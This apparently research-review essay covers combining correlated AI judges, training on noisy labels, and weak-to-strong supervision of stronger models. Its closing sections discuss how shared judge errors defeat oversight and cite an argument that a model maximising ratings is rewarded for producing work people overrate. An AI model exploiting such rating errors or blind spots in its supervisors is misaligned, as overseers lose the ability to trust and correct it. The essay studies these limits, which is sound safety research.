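*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far AI judges are from being independent. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as ground truth.

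The judges were right 68% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, given the correct answer and the difficulty of the item, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. (Having three possible answers helps the majority, because wrong votes can split between the two wrong ones.) The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, 70.7% for Dawid and Skene's method, and 72.2% for weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items.

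Kohli expresses the loss as an *effective number of votes*, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling. Give each of k judges a variable that is 1 when the judge is wrong about an item and 0 otherwise. Suppose every variable has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average then has variance

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

because the sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and taking the average divides the total by k². The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

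n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine of them were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would bring the total closer to 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, but never past it. The first five judges supply 1.95 effective votes, and the other four together add less than a quarter of a vote.

Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers left the figure almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Dropping Gemini from the panel raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

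People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions. This probably explains part of the result, but not most of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

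Human panels did better than the nine models, which were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 votes on three datasets of this kind. I would not rely on the exact ratio. The estimate draws ten labels at random from the hundred for each item, so it describes ten strangers from a large crowd rather than ten engineers who trained at the same company. The crowd's most common answer was also the answer key, so the crowd as a whole was right by definition, which limits how much its errors can overlap.

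### Better judges share more of their mistakes

The models in Kohli's panel are no longer at the frontier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. Its main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and they were worth 1.4 independent votes.

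Larger surveys found the same tendency among older models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

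Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this. Two good models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question count as sharing an error. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they did this with the ten weaker judges, who were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges who are wrong 8% of the time, a few bad labels in a hundred could cause a large share of the apparent errors.

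Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the high-confidence errors made by one decision model, Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Letting the cheap model decide the easy cases and passing the uncertain ones to an LLM can save money, but in the paper's tests this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers.

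Shared errors also bias comparisons between models. A judge that marks answers correct when they match its own will credit a model for making the same mistakes and mark a model down for being right where the judge is wrong. It is therefore a poor supervisor for a model more capable than itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this type overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues give an example in which the judge assessed free-form answers instead. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against 41%.

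The effective number of votes doesn't by itself predict how accurate a majority will be. Suppose three judges assess five changes. The first is wrong about changes 1 and 2, the second about 1 and 3, and the third about 2 and 3. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but the majority is wrong about changes 1, 2 and 3, so it is right only 40% of the time. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.17, and the formula gives 2.25 effective votes. Hossain and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of the eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

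### Modelling the dependence

One can estimate how the judges' votes depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with an Ising model. The model has a term for each judge's tendency to say yes and a term for each pair of judges, which is positive if the two tend to say yes together and negative if they tend not to.

In one constructed example with three judges, the first and third usually vote alike, the second usually opposes them, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. In one case, the first votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that uses each judge's exact error rate but assumes the judges' errors are independent gives "yes" a probability of 97%. The true probability is 4%, because this combination of votes occurs in about 0.5% of the cases where the correct answer is no and in only 0.02% of those where it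 is yes.

Dependence between judges can even be informative. Suppose the judges vote at random when the right answer is no, and nearly all vote the same way when it is yes, with that shared vote as likely to be "no" as "yes". Each judge alone is useless, and so is any weighted vote that assumes independence. But someone who knew the pattern could get almost every item right just by checking whether the judges agreed.

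On real tasks the gains are smaller but still considerable. With six LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the more flexible of two Ising models correctly determined whether a passage answered a question 90% of the time. A weighted vote that assumed independence got 82%, and an unweighted one 80%. For spotting toxic comments the three figures were 79%, 72% and 69%, and for detecting errors in summaries they were 68%, 61% and 60%.

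CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that a judge's score reflects both the quality of an answer and other things that influence many judges at once, such as the answer's length. It measures how the judges' scores rise and fall together, sets aside the links between particular pairs of judges, and extracts the few hidden factors that best explain the rest. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to scores for peer reviews of scientific papers, one of the factors was associated with longer reviews.

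CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. Majority voting is a weak method for numerical scores, however, and the reduction is about 9% compared with averaging the judges' scores. On six datasets with yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts, the better of CARE's two versions beat every other method on five. On one of those five, a comparison of summaries, it reached 81%, while the best rival reached 72%. But the two versions can differ widely. On a dataset of Reddit answers, one was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, which was worse than the majority vote. Without trusted labels, it may be hard to know which version to use.

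CARE did less well in an independent test by Ahn, which used five judges on three other benchmarks. It beat simple averaging but did slightly worse than Dawid and Skene's method. Kohli argues that methods of this kind cannot recover much from nine judges worth only two independent votes, but did not run CARE on them. Kohli instead weighted the judges using the correlations between their errors, calculated with the correct answers. This closed a fifth of the gap to what independent judges would achieve on RewardBench, but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset.

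### Where weighting works well

The most impressive result for combining weak judges comes from a system that assumes independence. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in a set covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The paper's system, Weaver, then chose one answer per question by combining 33 verifiers, a mix of LLM judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Weaver discards the worst verifiers, turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes, and estimates each verifier's accuracy from patterns of agreement, much as in the three-judge calculation above. It also uses correct answers for 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generated answers are right.

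Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer, 72.2% for taking the most common final answer, and 69.1% for averaging the scores of ten leading reward models. Only 91.9% of the questions had a correct answer among the hundred answers, so Weaver chose correctly on most of the questions where it could.

Weighting probably helped Weaver much more than Kohli's panel mainly because Weaver's verifiers varied more in quality. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average let bad verifiers outweigh good ones. Kohli's nine judges all had accuracies between 64% and 72%, which left little for weights to improve. The tasks also differ, since Weaver only has to rank one correct answer first out of a hundred, whereas Kohli's panel had to judge every item correctly. Even so, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding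 verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute partly to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

Results from Ahn's own method, AGORA, support this explanation. AGORA places every item on a single scale of quality and estimates how closely each judge's ratings follow that scale. Like Weaver, it assumes that judges err independently once the quality is fixed. Its advantage over Dawid and Skene's method is that it estimates fewer numbers, 25 instead of 125 for five judges using a five-point scale. With 1,600 news summaries to rate, the two methods matched human ratings equally well, with rank correlations of 0.556 and 0.555. With 50 summaries, AGORA kept 0.550 while the older method fell to 0.529, barely above a simple average at 0.526. Ahn also found that AGORA gained most over the average when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. So estimating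 reliability is worthwhile when some supervisors are much better than others, but it does little to prevent a mistake that the good ones share.

### Errors without a dissenting vote

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. The models often favoured the same wrong answer, and on some questions all 37 chose it.

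No method that uses only the votes can detect an error that all the judges share, because the votes would be identical if the unanimous answer were correct. Weighting the judges doesn't help, since the unanimous answer wins under any positive weights. Models of dependence can detect a shared mistake only if some judges don't make it, because they rely on patterns of disagreement. CARE normally assumes that the strongest influence common to the judges is quality, so if the strongest is a preference for long answers, its estimate of quality will measure length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where that assumption is in doubt.

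A single dissenter may not be enough to reveal the problem. Suppose nine reviewers judge 90 ordinary changes correctly, then review ten that store passwords insecurely. Eight reviewers approve all ten, and the ninth, who recognizes the flaw, rejects them. Dawid and Skene's method will estimate the eight reviewers' accuracy at 100% and the ninth's at 90%, when the true figures are the reverse.

Developers often keep only the training examples on which enough judges agree. In Kohli's data, keeping only the unanimous items would cut the share of wrong labels from 28% to 9%. But every judge made the same mistake on the items that are still mislabeled, so the filter removes much of the harmless random noise and keeps the errors most likely to be systematic.

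Finding an error that every supervisor makes requires information beyond their votes. Peer prediction, which pays supervisors according to how their reports relate to one another's, does not provide this information. Weighting supervisors by how much their labels improve the student helps only if someone can measure the improvement against the truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. The company would learn more about the password changes from one security audit than from nine more reviewers with the same training.

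## Training methods made for noisy labels

Some labels will be wrong however carefully a company combines its reviewers' verdicts, and the company still has to train a student model on them. Training adjusts the model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. Most methods for noisy labels change either how the loss is computed or which examples count towards it.

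### Correcting the loss

The lenient reviewer approves 95% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones. If only 30% of the changes of some type are sound, she approves 56.5% of that type. A student that approves all of these changes disagrees with her on 43.5% of them, while a student that rejects them all disagrees on 56.5%. Ordinary training therefore favours approving them all, which is wrong for 70% of the changes.

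Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to choose penalties that remove this bias. Suppose the student approves a change. If we knew the truth, we would set the penalty at 0 for a sound change and 1 for a flawed one. We know only the reviewer's verdict, so we look for a penalty *a* to apply when she approved and a penalty *r* to apply when she rejected, such that the average over her possible verdicts equals the true penalty:

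0.95a + 0.05r = 0 (the change is sound)

0.40a + 0.60r = 1 (the change is flawed)

The solution is a = −0.05/0.55, or about −0.09, and r = 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. The same steps give the penalties for a student that rejects.

| Student's verdict | Disagreement with the reviewer | Penalty if she approved | Penalty if she rejected | Average corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 43.5% | −0.09 | 1.73 | 0.70 |
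| Reject | 56.5% | 1.09 | −0.73 | 0.30 |

The averages in the last column are the student's true error rates, so training now favours rejecting, and nobody had to find out which of the reviewer's verdicts were wrong. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives the general formula. If the two classes are +1 and −1, e(y) is the supervisor's error rate on items of class y, and ℓ(t, y) is the ordinary loss for answer t and label y, the corrected loss is

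[(1 − e(−y)) ℓ(t, y) − e(y) ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − e(+1) − e(−1)).

When the supervisor is poor, the division spreads the penalties over a wide range. If the reviewer approved 75% of sound changes and 70% of flawed ones, the denominator would be 0.05 and the penalties would range from −14 to 15. They would still average out to the true error rate, but only over a very large number of labels.

The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for every change of a given class. Suppose the 40% is only an average, and the reviewer approves every change that stores passwords insecurely. On those changes, a student that approves gets an average penalty of −0.09 and a student that rejects gets 1.09. The correction has increased the advantage of copying her mistake from 1 to 1.18. The negative average is a sign of the problem, because a true error rate can't be below zero. But if she approved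 only 95% of the insecure changes, the average would no longer be negative, and her verdicts would be indistinguishable from those on a type of change that is always sound.

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the correction to any number of classes and to deep networks. They call it "backward" correction because it multiplies the losses by the inverse of the confusion matrix. Their "forward" correction applies the matrix to the student's predictions instead. If the student gives "sound" a probability of 30%, the corrected prediction is that our reviewer will approve 56.5% of the time, and training compares this with her actual verdicts. Forward correction usually worked better in their tests.

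In one test they relabelled 60% of the handwritten 2s as 7s, 60% of the 7s as 1s and 60% of the 3s as 8s, and swapped 5s and 6s at the same rate. The wrong label was then more common than the right one for five of the ten digits. A network with no correction got 53% of test digits right, about what one would expect if it had learned the wrong label for those five. With forward correction and the true matrix, it got 97.3%, close to the 97.9% it reached with clean labels. Correction can therefore work even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones in a class, provided that the matrix is known and holds for every example in that class.

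When Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from the noisy labels, accuracy on the same test was only 64.9%. Their estimator uses an anchor point for each class, which is the item most likely to have that class's label. But here a 2 had a 60% chance of being labeled "7" and a real 7 had only a 40% chance, so the estimator would tend to pick a 2 as the anchor for the 7s. On CIFAR-100, with 60% of labels moved to a similar class, the network's accuracy was 17% with no correction, 68% with the true matrix and 16% with the estimated one.

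They also tested forward correction on the million badly labelled clothing photographs in Clothing1M, where it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. The gain may have been small because the labelling errors depend heavily on the photograph, as Chen and colleagues later found. Training on 50,000 trusted labels gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million photographs with forward correction and then on the 50,000 with trusted labels.

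### Losses that tolerate noise

The matrix may be unnecessary if the errors are uniform because, by Angluin and Laird's formula, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is then the most accurate. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) makes the same point about Natarajan's correction, which only rescales and shifts the count of errors when they are uniform.

Networks need a smoother loss than a count of errors, and the usual choice, cross-entropy, does not share this property. Its value is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gave to the label, and it has no upper limit. A label to which the student gave 1% costs 4.6, and one to which it gave 0.01% costs 9.2, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. A simple robust alternative is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, its average becomes

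(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p),

where p is now the probability of the true label. This is lowest when p is 1, as it would be without noise. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) credits Ghosh and colleagues with results on losses of this kind for symmetric noise below 50%.

A cap on the penalty also weakens the influence of correct labels on hard items, and these losses can be difficult to train with. When Patrini and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-100 without adding any noise, cross-entropy reached 68.5% accuracy, while three robust losses reached 58%, 51% and 1.4%. Robust losses don't protect against the password error either, because a student that confidently approves the insecure changes has a loss of nearly zero on them with or without a cap.

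Developers now use the same idea when a language model writes the labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) fine-tuned small models to find names of people, places and other things in text. A labeller can miss a name, mark the wrong words or choose the wrong category, and the method treats these types of error separately. Across four datasets, each with three sets of LLM-written labels, this worked better than treating all errors alike. The labelling models differed in their errors, and the robust losses helped most when they matched the errors of the particular model, so developers still need to know something about the supervisor's mistakes.

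### Picking out the bad labels

Networks tend to learn the regularities in a dataset before they memorise its exceptions. Examples whose labels break the pattern therefore have a high loss early in training, and many of these labels are wrong. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks together. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network learns only from those. This exchange makes each network less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes. DivideMix (2020) fits two bell curves to the losses to separate the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group. It then discards the labels of the high-loss group and trains on those examples with labels predicted by the networks.

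Confident learning looks for labels that are probably wrong, which people can then delete or check. It scores each item with a model that was not trained on that item. Suppose the model gives "flawed" an average probability of 70% on the changes labelled "flawed". This average becomes the threshold for that class. If the model gives "flawed" a probability of 85% on a change labelled "sound", confident learning counts the label as a probable mistake. The number of items with each pair of given and probable labels also gives an estimate of the confusion matrix.

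These methods treat disagreement between a label and the general pattern as evidence that the label is wrong. This is reasonable if the errors have no pattern of their own. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* notes that a sufficiently accurate model can identify mislabelled examples when the chance of an error does not depend on the item's features. But if nine out of ten reviewers approve insecure password storage and one rejects it, a student that learns these proportions has a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.11, on each approval and −log 0.1, or 2.3, on each rejection, so selecting the low-loss examples keeps the nine wrong labels and discards the correct one.

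### Modelling each labeller

The previous section's aggregation methods reduce several labels to one before training starts. Another approach is to record who gave each label and train the student on all of them. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Who Said What*, using photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time.

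The researchers trained a network on 126,522 images graded by doctors. They gave it a separate output for each of 30 doctors and one for all the others together, and trained each output to predict the grades of its doctor or group. At test time they averaged the 31 predictions. Three retina specialists had discussed every disagreement about the test images until they reached a consensus, so the network was not rewarded for copying the original graders. Training on the doctors' average opinion gave an error rate of 23.8%. Separate outputs reduced it to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each output reduced it further, to 20.6%. Cleaning up the labels with an EM algorithm before training barely helped, giving an error rate of 23.7%.

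Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought this approach to language-model fine-tuning. Each labeller has an expertise score β between 0 and 1. If the student gives answer y a probability p(y) and there are K possible answers, the model predicts that the labeller will give y with probability

βp(y) + (1 − β)/K.

REALM assumes that a labeller either answers as the student would or guesses at random. Suppose the student gives a probability of 1% to the label that someone chose on a yes-or-no question. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6. REALM reduces it to 2.8 if the labeller's reliability score, β, is 0.9, and to 0.8 if β is 0.1, so an unreliable labeller's labels change the student's answers much less. Training adjusts the scores and the student together. If someone's labels often disagree with what the student has learned from everyone's labels, a lower β fits them better.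 This works even with one label per item, where a majority vote has nothing to combine.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowd workers' labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. It beat every applicable rival, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, in all 12 configurations, with an average lead of 2.9 percentage points over the strongest. The test favoured REALM because they built each pool from the most and least accurate workers. With simulated labellers on question-answering tasks, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations.

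The gains persisted when some of those simulated labellers made what Ghiasvand and colleagues call systematic errors. However, each labeller's wrong answers were shifted from the right one by an amount particular to that labeller. The errors depended only on the labeller and the correct answer, so a student could still learn which labellers to discount. If most labellers share a blind spot, REALM fails as Dawid and Skene's method does, by rating the dissenters as unreliable. Guan and colleagues' 31 outputs would likewise reproduce a misreading that all the doctors had learned.

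### Early evidence that students can beat their labels

Experiments with small networks have shown that a student can be far more accurate than its training labels. Guan and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. With correct labels, it misclassified 1.0% of test digits. When they changed half of the labels to random wrong ones, the error rate rose to only 2.3%, and with 80% wrong it rose to 8.2%. They corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing several labels for the same image. They concluded that a teacher's accuracy does not limit the student, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

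The student needs more data when the labels are noisy. Guan and colleagues calculated how much information a label carries about the true class. For ten equally common classes, a label that is always correct carries 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while one that is correct 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the noisy labels are equivalent to about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels produced a similar result.

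In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added a growing number of randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly, although its training labels were only about one percentage point more accurate than chance. On CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of picture, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. They attribute this to random labels pushing the network in different directions and roughly cancelling out, while the correct labels all push the same way. The number of correct labels still had to grow with the noise. To reach 90% on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 with fifty.

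Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect with human errors. They trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data didn't include which moves were good or how strong the players were. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500.

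The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% spread their choices over a dozen bad ones, a model that picks moves in proportion to their probability will play the best move 40% of the time. At a low "temperature", a setting that favours the most likely moves, it will play the best move almost every time, in effect taking a majority vote of the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a model that picks moves in proportion to their probability can never beat the best of the people it learned from, but a low-temperature model can. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, probably those where individual players tend to blunder.

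The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in this dataset than in those from weaker players. They suggest that the players' mistakes were not different enough to cancel out. They also caution that averaging away errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of any human expert.

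Their follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), made the role of independent errors explicit. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong, independently of the others. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors about any one fact were spread over many different answers, so the true answer was usually the most common.

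Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be false. A model can still surpass each of its sources if people write more about subjects they know. If lawyers write most of what the model reads about law, the true answer can be the most common one in its training data even though most people would get it wrong. A company can't rely on this when it assigns code changes to whichever reviewer is free, because it isn't choosing reviewers by what they know.

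### Do these results make flawed feedback harmless?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. One is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors, so a model that learns faithfully from human feedback learns something other than what people want. If a system were powerful enough to maximise the ratings, he argues, the results would be fatal.

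Critics who doubt that predictable errors are such a serious problem have cited Rolnick and colleagues, who tested biased labels as well as random ones. In the biased tests, the wrong labels for a digit tended to be the digits most easily confused with it. With twenty noisy labels for every correct one, the bias made little difference over most of its range. The critics argue that accuracy would otherwise have fallen steadily as the errors became more predictable.

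But Rolnick and colleagues never made a wrong label more common than the correct one. At the strongest bias they tried, the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct label, and accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as choosing between the two at random. A network that learns how often each label occurs and answers with the most common one would behave this way. Its accuracy would change little while the correct label was the most common and collapse once a wrong label became more common. The noise also depended only on the digit, not on the particular image, and Rolnick and colleagues limited their conclusions to errors not chosen by an adversary.

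The critics can partly answer this with a result from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Accuracy fell noticeably as Rolnick and colleagues added random labels, even though the correct label remained the most common, so the networks were not simply predicting the most common label. The most likely explanation is a shortage of data, since the same paper found that noisier sets need more correct labels. The result complicates the account of how networks handle noise, but it doesn't suggest that they would avoid learning an error made by most of the labellers. The digit experiment by Patrini and colleagues did include such errors, and the network learned them when it was trained without the true confusion matrix.

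The critics also point to Burns and colleagues, who found that students trained on the same weak supervisor's labels kept improving as they got larger. If, as a rough reading of that paper's charts suggests, the supervisor is right on 60% of the yes-or-no items, and the student agrees with it on 90% of those and 70% of the others, then the student is wrong on 34% of all items. On 28% of all items, it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. Some of that 28% is not copying, because a student trained on ground truth would also miss some questions that are hard for every model. Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes also fell as the students grew. But in the experiments described earlier, where the student could easily predict the supervisor's answers, it learned the mistakes too.

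The reply to the critics is therefore right about what Rolnick and colleagues tested. Like Zhu and colleagues' analysis, those results suggest that wrong labels do little lasting damage if they are a minority for each kind of item and there is plenty of data. The results don't show how often the most common human verdict is itself wrong. Zhu and colleagues' estimate of no more than about 4% was for simple pictures, not for code that the reviewers cannot follow. Even a small share of such errors might matter for the system Yudkowsky describes. An image classifier has no control over how often mislabelled kinds of picture appear in its test, whereas a model trained to maximise ratings is rewarded for producing the work that people overrate.

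## Training a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's labels

Most of the students described so far had to learn their task from noisy labels, whereas a large pretrained model may already be able to do it. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how much this helps, and much of the later work follows their design.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For the language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, with the two answers about equally common in each dataset. The supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as 70% "yes", so they included the supervisor's confidence in each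 answer.

In the chess task, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training. In RLHF, a reward model that makes such predictions scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to raise those scores. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a chatbot with them.

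Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Higher or about the same | Rewarding confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 for narrow gaps | Lower | Intermediate supervisors |
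| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Higher or about the same | Extra training on the chatbot answers |

In chess, training a series of progressively larger models helped when the first supervisor was much smaller than the final student. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The same procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Some chess students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this decline, because it compares a student with its supervisor and not with the model before fine-tuning.

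Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, so the poor result there matters most for current practice. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first learned to predict the text of all the chatbot answers, without seeing which ones people preferred. It reached 0.3 to 0.4 when Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the point where the student was most accurate. They needed ground truth to find that point, so the result shows what better stopping could achieve, but the method isn't usable in practice.

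Stopping early helps because students gradually learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, accuracy often began to fall well before the student had finished its first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. Stopping when the student best predicted a separate set of the supervisor's labels gave only a third of that improvement.

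### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The method that worked best on the language tasks adds a second term to the loss. If CE is cross-entropy and α is a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − α) × CE(student's probability, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's probability, student's own verdict),

where the verdict is the student's probability rounded to a plain yes or no. This is the same as training the student towards a blend of the two:

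target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives a code change a 70% chance of being sound and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0 (flawed). Ordinary training would move the student's estimate towards 70%. With α at 0.5, the target is 35%, so training still raises the estimate a little. With α at 0.75, the target is 17.5%, so training lowers it slightly.

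Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore first learns the task from the supervisor's labels, then trains increasingly on its own answers. Once α exceeds one half, the target favors the student's answer even if the supervisor assigns a probability of 1 to the opposite answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and on a few tasks the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because a student only slightly more capable than its supervisor is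 less likely to be right when the two disagree.

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004 training a classifier to be confident about unlabelled items too, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few items. Researchers on noisy labels had also used a blend of the given label and the model's own prediction since at least 2014. Pretraining makes the blend much more useful here, because the student's own prediction contains knowledge that did not come from the labels.

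A student can also become confident by giving the same answer to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of the items in each batch counted as "yes", instead of rounding at 50%. This was reasonable because they had already balanced the two answers. The adjusted cutoff made little difference on most tasks and a large difference on a few, and some related confidence losses failed without it or when one answer was much more common than the other. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the right share from the supervisor's labels. But the lenient reviewer described earlier approves 73% of changes when only 60% are sound, so a cutoff based on her labels would count too many changes as sound.

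The older methods for noisy labels did badly in the same experiments. Neither using a noise-tolerant loss nor adding random errors to the labels improved on cross-entropy. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were. Burns and colleagues caution that they did not tune these methods carefully. Still, one would expect the noise-tolerant loss to fail if the errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

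### Two ways in which the experiments may be too easy

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences, which they call "disanalogies", between their experiments and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results look better than they should.

One difference from the superhuman case is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting people's mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting those of a much smaller model. PGR fell almost to zero when the question included the supervisor's answer, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

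The other is "pretraining leakage". The student's pretraining data included many examples of people correctly answering questions much like those in the test, so fine-tuning may only have had to bring out abilities that data already contained. No text contains examples of superhuman performance, so a superhuman model's best abilities may be harder to bring out.

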